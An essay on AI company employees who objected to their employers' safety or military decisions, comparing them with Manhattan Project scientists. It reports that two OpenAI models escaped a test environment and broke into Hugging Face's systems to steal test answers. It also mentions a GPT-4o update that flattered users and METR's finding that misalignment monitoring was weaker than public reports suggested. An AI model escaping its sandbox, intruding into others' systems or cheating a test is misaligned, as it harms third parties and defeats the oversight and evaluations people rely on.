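In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported a few days later, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20 percent. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

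Leike had more standing than nearly any other safety employee, and the company had publicly promised the computing power, but he had no way to make it keep that promise.

That same week the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

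Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel the shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees they could keep their shares and that it was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism.

This is the clearest case of an AI company giving way to a dissenter. It took a reporter, leaked documents and someone willing to lose a fortune. The concession was easy for OpenAI to make because it did not affect any model or release date.

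OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024 is harder to judge. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a memo about how badly OpenAI protected its secrets from foreign spies, and had sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for going to the board and, when it later fired him, told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

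OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He had sent a document about preparing for AGI to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. OpenAI said the document contained confidential information, because one line mentioned planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. A spokesperson said the concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

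In both accounts, he shared the document, and many companies would fire someone for that. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI would have fired him for it if he had never written to the board, and nobody outside the company can establish that. California's SB 53 could matter in a dispute like this because it puts most of the burden of proof on the company.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

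In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
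- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

All four of the signers who still worked at OpenAI left out their names.

The companies have taken some steps to help staff raise concerns. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published such a policy in full. In its safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use nondisparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

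The fourth request was always the least likely to succeed, because it would let an employee decide when the company's own procedures had failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge this or publish something useful to a rival. But if the company refuses the request, an employee who has tried every internal route and still believes a model is dangerous has to either stay silent or break a contract.

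### Google and the Pentagon

More people have lost their jobs over objections to military work than over any other kind. In April 2024 Google fired about fifty employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said the employees had disrupted its offices. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware work at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization had deserved more deliberation.

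The most detailed account of an attempt to stop such a contract from the inside is *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by the safety researcher Alex Turner. By his account, he tried nearly every route open to a well-connected employee. He talked to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and later had lunch with him. He tried to get prominent AI researchers at a conference to take a stand. When people inside Google stopped answering, he messaged the chief executive directly. He also proposed a framework, which he says was never evaluated.

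Turner did find some sympathy. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Google then quietly signed its deal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, maintained that the company's AI principles had not changed. This is Turner's account of private conversations, and the managers might describe them differently. Still, Google signed even though Turner had reached people near the top and nobody seems to have blocked his objection on the way.

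After he left, a Google director resigned in June 2026 and said that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. The researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori left over contracts already in force, not over a speculative AI apocalypse.

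Both spoke to the BBC, and *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work") (王, 2026) relays the interviews in Chinese. Under the contract, the Pentagon can use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, including classified work, but should not use them for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kirsch said that Google apparently had no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about how it was deployed. If he is right, a safety researcher at Google could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting those limits, even if the company had a good procedure for raising concerns.

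Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she may not criticize Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, arguing that stating facts is not criticism. She also said that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and strict rules against retaliation. Both statements can be true, since staff may distrust a channel even if it works as described. But if her contract does ban criticism for life, that term is close to what OpenAI gave up in 2024, and it would undermine any promise that staff can speak freely.

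None of these resignations is known to have changed the contract. Several other companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, signed similar ones.

### A statement that executives could sign

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Within a week of the news, staff at competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signers at an early count and more than 1,300 by September.

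The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*) that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

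This was not quite dissent, because the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A junior researcher took little risk by signing something the boss had signed. The signers also blamed competition between companies and countries, so no employer had to admit a fault of its own.

Executives' support made the statement harder for officials in Washington to ignore, though, and made it safer for staff to say more. Seventy-six signers added personal comments, some of which went well beyond the shared text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, called the competition "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival required coordinating to slow it down.

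### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing anyway because they believed any rival who got there first would be less careful.

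Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI company employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are. Nolan mentions no action against either of them. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, since many companies would not let a manager say such things about their main product.

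But a company can tolerate criticism without acting on it. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic removed a pledge to halt model development if it failed to control the risks. Under the pledge, an employee who thought the risks were out of control could say that the company was breaking its own rule. Now the employee is offering an opinion about how much risk is acceptable, which managers can overrule more easily.

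Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders introduced the bill that month, though he had presumably been preparing it before Coxon resigned, and it has not become law. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk, partly driven by AI company chief executives' own calls for a slowdown.

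Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. People who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned but lose the rest, so someone with doubts probably had a strong financial reason to wait before leaving.

### Has an objection ever delayed a model?

Staff objections came closest to succeeding in the summer of 2026. After the break-ins by their models, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, partly in response to staff concern, according to Nolan. She describes a pause in training, while Huamani reports that the companies paused some evaluations until they had better monitoring. Pausing only those evaluations would have been a much smaller concession. Neither company paused long enough to change the overall pace much. OpenAI began training a far more powerful model on August 28. In November, the evaluation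 group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

The break-ins may have contributed more to the pauses than the objections did. Managers could see for themselves that the break-ins were embarrassing and dangerous, and any competent company would have stopped to investigate. Staff concern probably made the pauses easier to order.

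In April 2025, OpenAI overruled some of its own expert testers, according to a review it later published. The testers had said that the behavior of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked it. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In the review, OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking future launches.

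The testers had no data to counter the company's measurements, only their judgment, which turned out to be right. OpenAI could admit the mistake because users had already noticed it and the release could be undone. With a catastrophic risk, nobody can count on the public noticing the mistake first or on being able to reverse it.

The government caused the longest known delays of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. Worried employees may have supplied some of the evidence behind those decisions, but if they did, their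 role would probably stay secret.

| Who | Objected to | Route and audience | What changed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Too little priority and computing power for safety | Company leaders, then a public post | OpenAI dissolved his team | Left his job |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI's conduct on AGI; the ban on criticism | Refused to sign, then the press | OpenAI gave up most of the bans | Left his job; risked his shares |
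| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak protection against spies | Memo to colleagues and board members | Unknown | OpenAI fired him; the reason is disputed |
| Testers, OpenAI, 2025 | A model's odd behavior | Internal review before release | OpenAI released it, withdrew it and changed its review | None known |
| Turner, Google, 2026 | The Pentagon contract | Senior managers and outside researchers | Google signed | Left his job |
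| Kirsch and Liguori, Google, 2026 | Military use and weak oversight | Resignation and the press | Nothing visible | Left their jobs; Liguori also risked a legal claim |
| More than 1,300 staff, 2026 | No means of slowing the whole industry | Public statement to the US government | May have contributed to brief pauses | None known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Resignation and a public post | Much more public attention | Left his job |

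### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

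An employee who had seen those examples and found the public report too reassuring could not have explained why in public without disclosing confidential material. METR could at least state its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. This good outcome depended on Anthropic choosing not to use those rights.

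The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

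That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing a recipe for faster progress would speed up the race that many of these employees fear. But staff are then least free to discuss the evidence that best shows how fast AI is advancing. A worried employee could usefully take a claim to METR's staff, who can check it against internal data and describe it without its secret details. This would work only if employees may approach them without asking a manager first.

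### The pause in cryptography research

Over the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei reports that the parties kept the matter secret for months and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. But sources in a Reuters story a day later, which The Jerusalem Post printed as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, say that all three paused, with Anthropic stopping in October and Google's work nearly at a standstill in November.

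Here the government used secrecy to slow research down, and many safety staff might have welcomed that. But staff who thought the companies should warn the public sooner could not say so without revealing the discovery. Nor could they argue in public that the pause was a mistake because weaknesses are easier to fix once people understand them.

The NSA is now considering a rule that people in the AI industry must hold a security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. It may also ask to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they took effect, an official could end a company mathematician's work by withdrawing her clearance, and she would have little chance of getting a court to review the decision. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this work proceeds and "who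 sees what when". He may be right about code-breaking, where the government has an unusually strong interest. But officials could make a similar argument about other dangerous abilities of AI models, such as helping to design biological weapons.

Staff may also find it hard to learn what their employer has already agreed to, and an engineer who never sees a contract has little to base an objection on. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

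### Safety teams and auditors by December 31

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

A new safety team may matter most at xAI, where former employees anonymously told The Verge in February 2026 that safety had become "a dead org." The team would at least give someone with a concern a colleague whose job is to listen. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have large safety teams, so the auditors are the bigger change there. An auditor could compare managers' account of a test with the account of the person who ran it. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that wants to be hired again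 has a reason not to press too hard.

The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are due to hire their auditors. Those standards could let auditors interview staff in private and require the auditors to tell someone outside the company what they hear. Without such rules, an auditor might speak only to managers and not to an employee who disagrees with them.

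## How far does the comparison with AGI programs hold?

People who compare today's AI researchers with the scientists of 1945 draw opposite lessons. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the bomb scientists knew the risks better than anyone but "felt impotent" to limit them, and that AI engineers are now raising similar alarms. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a heavy responsibility to go with it. Both are partly right, because the scientists had a lot of influence over whether the United States built a bomb but very little over what it did with one.

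### What people infer from the bomb

Katja Grace examined the story that Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. She did the research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), Szilard predicted well, but his results were mixed. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

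Szilard's campaign to stop physicists from publishing went better for a while. Ord writes that Fermi opposed secrecy but gave way in March 1939, when Szilard and Teller outvoted him. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, and within weeks German officials were meeting in secret about fission. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, which fell far behind for other reasons too. She also found that the Einstein letter led to a government committee but apparently not to the later acceleration, so Posner overstates its effect when he writes that it precipitated the Manhattan Project.

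AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) treats Szilard's patent as a fairly good match for AI safety work, because in both cases a few people acted early on a new danger that most scientists did not worry about. That was a fair description of AI safety in 2016, but more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including chief scientists, have since signed a public warning. Objectors now look more like Szilard in 1945, when his petition had seventy signatures, than in 1934, when he had almost no support.

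The race with Germany also shows that people can overestimate a rival. German leaders decided against a crash program in June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the American one. In the late 1950s American officials again feared falling behind, this time in long-range missiles, and hurried to build their own. By 1961 American intelligence could find only four such missiles in the Soviet Union, while the United States had about forty. An AI researcher who is told that a rival leaves no time for caution should therefore ask for the evidence. AI companies can partly check such claims by testing the models their rivals sell. But they can't see a rival's unreleased models, and a secret government program would hide still more.

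*Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) focuses more on conscience than on strategy. Nielsen met a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent and explained that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen thinks people in this position can learn from how the bomb scientists reasoned at the time, but he does not feel confident enough to recommend a choice.

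Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on it. He found them so similar to the reasons AI developers give that he expects someone to build superintelligence if it is possible. One case can't support that much confidence. Of the five major powers that tried to build a bomb during the war, only the United States succeeded, but the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested one by 1964.

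### The doubters

Around 2019 Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, argued that the comparison borrows the prestige of a famous success without earning it. Some of their five differences have aged better than others:

| Their point | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physicists had finished the basic science before the project began, but nobody understands the principles of intelligence | Still true, though companies have made AI far more capable without that understanding |
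| The bomb was a well-defined problem with an obvious test, and AGI is not | Still true |
| The government gathered the best experts in one effort under military control | Still a difference, because companies compete for the experts |
| Only a state at war would spend $2 billion, or about $30 billion today | Out of date, because several technology companies each spend more than that in a year |
| Fear of Hitler gave the work an urgency that AI lacks | Mostly out of date |

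On urgency, Ord also hoped in 2022 that AI might escape an arms race, because it was not a weapon and the world was not on the brink of total war. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Martin and Halina accept one similarity, that the people in charge seldom listen to specialists about how to use a technology, and cite the Franck Report as their example. They prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is a good model for how AI spreads through an economy, but it is less helpful to an employee who fears a catastrophe, because electrical engineers did not have to worry that the grid might escape their control.

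Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is more sympathetic to them. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the analogy is "not monolithic", because different studies pick different episodes. Writers who want international inspections study the International Atomic Energy Agency, and those who worry about rivalry between governments study deterrence. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, which she did not review, turns to the mass movement for a nuclear freeze. Choosing an episode to fit the question is reasonable, but it also helps writers find precedents for policies they already favor.

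Hatz's review covers Szilard's secrecy campaign, Bohr's appeals and the failed American plan for international control, but not the Franck Report, the petition or the Oppenheimer hearing. The works she describes are mostly about how governments and companies should control AI, not how an employee can get a warning to someone with the power to act on it.

She defends the analogy by arguing that many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history can supply useful concepts, for instance, or examples of what to avoid. But this defense doesn't cover a prediction that managers will ignore their safety staff as officials ignored Franck. That prediction depends on conditions inside AI companies being similar in the ways that mattered in 1945.

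### A weapon that works and a system that may not

The Chicago scientists expected the bomb to work and objected to how the government would use it. Much of the worry inside AI companies is instead about misalignment, the risk that a system will not do what its makers intend.

Safety researchers in AGI programs are better placed to object than the Manhattan Project's physicists were. Officials could treat physicists as amateurs on the bomb's use, which was a political and military question, but a model's behavior is within a safety researcher's field. A misaligned model also threatens the company that built it, as the uranium solution threatened the plant at Oak Ridge. After OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI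 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Staff who object to a military contract don't have this advantage. Like Franck, they are arguing about the use of something that works, and Google signed with the Pentagon over staff objections.

### A danger nobody can calculate

Bethe could answer Teller's question about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere with a calculation, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for misalignment. Researchers can test how a model behaves, but that does not establish how a more capable model will behave outside the test.

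Surveys are a poor substitute. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical estimate rose from 5 to 10 percent when the question was specifically about a disaster caused by losing control of AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Losing control is only one route to such a disaster, so it can't be the likelier of the two. The answers are evidently rough guesses. But even the lower one is far above the limit of three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton:

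0.05 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 17,000.

When no calculation can settle a risk, a lot depends on who has to prove what. Ord recounts that in 1939 Fermi and Szilard each thought he was being conservative about the chain reaction. Fermi meant that scientists should play down a dramatic possibility, while Szilard meant that they should assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord has seen AI developers and safety experts misunderstand each other in the same way.

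An objector who must prove that a model is dangerous will usually lose, but might win if the manager had to prove that it was safe. Hatz describes a proposal to borrow a principle from nuclear power regulation, under which developers must show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. The manager would then have to supply the missing calculation.

### A permanent job

Franck's committee wrote its report in about nine days, and its members had other work to do. An AI company pays its safety staff to look for dangers all year and can hardly tell them that the subject is outside their job. Safety staff are therefore much better placed to find a problem than the Chicago scientists were.

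Safety staff are not much better placed to stop anything than the Manhattan Project scientists were, since the company decides what they study and whether to keep their team. OpenAI dissolved the team that Leike had led. A company with a safety team can also claim that objectors have already been heard, much as Captain Arneson did in 1946 by citing the Scientific Panel.

Safety staff's salaries are a smaller problem than they might seem, because the scientists whom later critics took as models were not all independent either. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) reviews a history by Benjamin Wilson that looks at the physicists Bethe and Richard Garwin. The two submitted a draft to *Scientific American* supporting a weapon, but after a good deal of "hand-holding" by the magazine, they published an article against it. Both had contracts with weapons makers at the time, yet their article became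 an example for a later generation of scientists.

### Leaving and speaking out

Rotblat could leave Los Alamos only if he kept his reasons to himself, whereas an AI researcher can resign, explain why online and find work at a competitor. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* makes the same contrast, noting that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent while the warnings about AI are public.

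Objectors in AGI programs are clearly stronger than those in the Manhattan Project were, but they also have more people to persuade. In 1945 one President could have withheld the only atomic bombs in the world, whereas an AI researcher who convinces her chief executive slows down only one company. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all held back. Szilard faced this problem in 1939, when his agreement with Fermi achieved little because Joliot-Curie declined to join.

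This helps explain why the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to the US government instead of their employers. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. No one running the Manhattan Project endorsed Szilard's petition.

If the government ran a single AGI program, a few officials could slow the whole American effort, but staff might lose the freedom to explain a resignation. The Department of Energy has already called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a warning from Schmidt and two other prominent figures in AI that treating the race this way could backfire.

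### No bombing order to oppose

Szilard's petition concerned one decision by one man. An AI company trains a model, uses it internally, sells it, updates it and signs contracts for it, and it isn't obvious which of these steps to oppose. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test that they had succeeded, while researchers do not agree on how they would recognize AGI. A promise to stop when AGI arrives would therefore be hard to enforce.

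AGI programs build one model after another, which mostly weakens objectors because managers can defend each step as a small one. But it also gives objectors more than one chance, whereas the Franck Report came too late for the decision it was about. A researcher who loses an argument over one model can use that model's failures in the argument over the next, as long as the failures are small enough to survive. She could also ask managers to write down beforehand which test results would make them stop. Several of the nuclear safety studies in Hatz's review recommend thresholds of this kind.

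### When AI does the research

The Manhattan Project could not easily replace its best physicists, which gave them leverage. AI staff have had similar leverage, but it may not last, because AI now does some of their work. Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic produces 80 percent of its code with its own AI coding tool, and that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of serving its users by 20 percent.

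Even when AI writes most of the code, people still decide what to build, and for now those people may be harder to replace than before. If AI takes over those decisions too, a company could lose many of its researchers and carry on. It would also have fewer human witnesses to any danger. Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge by watching people work and asking them questions.

The bomb scientists rarely used their leverage during the war. Rotblat was the only one known to have left on principle, and his departure did not delay the bomb. The threat to leave carried more weight after the war, when many could leave together. AI staff who want to use the same threat would probably have to act together, and do so before their employers can do without them.

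### Which lessons need a war?

Some of the obstacles that dissenting scientists faced in 1945 came from the war. The Army could hold Szilard's petition for a week and then keep it secret for more than a decade. Officials could answer any proposal for delay by pointing to how many people were dying. A company that holds back a model for a month loses revenue and may delay a useful discovery, but it doesn't prolong a war. An employee can also write directly to the chief executive, as Turner did at Google. The petition's failure to reach Truman is therefore a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary AI company.

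The objections that reached officials are a better guide for AGI programs. Byrnes and Stimson gave them less weight than the advantage the bomb would bring. Officials can reason this way in peacetime too, as Truman did when he overruled the General Advisory Committee on the hydrogen bomb.

People without power can sometimes change a decision. Segrè and Feynman had no authority over the Oak Ridge plant, but the Army shared their interest in avoiding an accident. The scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill had powerful allies, though they had no votes in Congress themselves. AI staff can look for interests they share with decision-makers and for powerful allies.

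Soviet spying also offers a lesson that applies outside wartime. Hatz reports that Ord uses this lesson to argue against putting off safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready. If even Los Alamos could not keep its main ideas from leaking, a leading AI company should expect rivals close behind it and little time for safety work at the end.

The Chicago scientists could start campaigning within weeks of Japan's surrender in 1945. Staff in a secret AGI program might have no such date to wait for, because secrecy can outlast a war or begin without one. The government took away Oppenheimer's clearance nine years after the surrender, and in 2026 the NSA asked AI companies to pause cryptography research while the public knew nothing about it.
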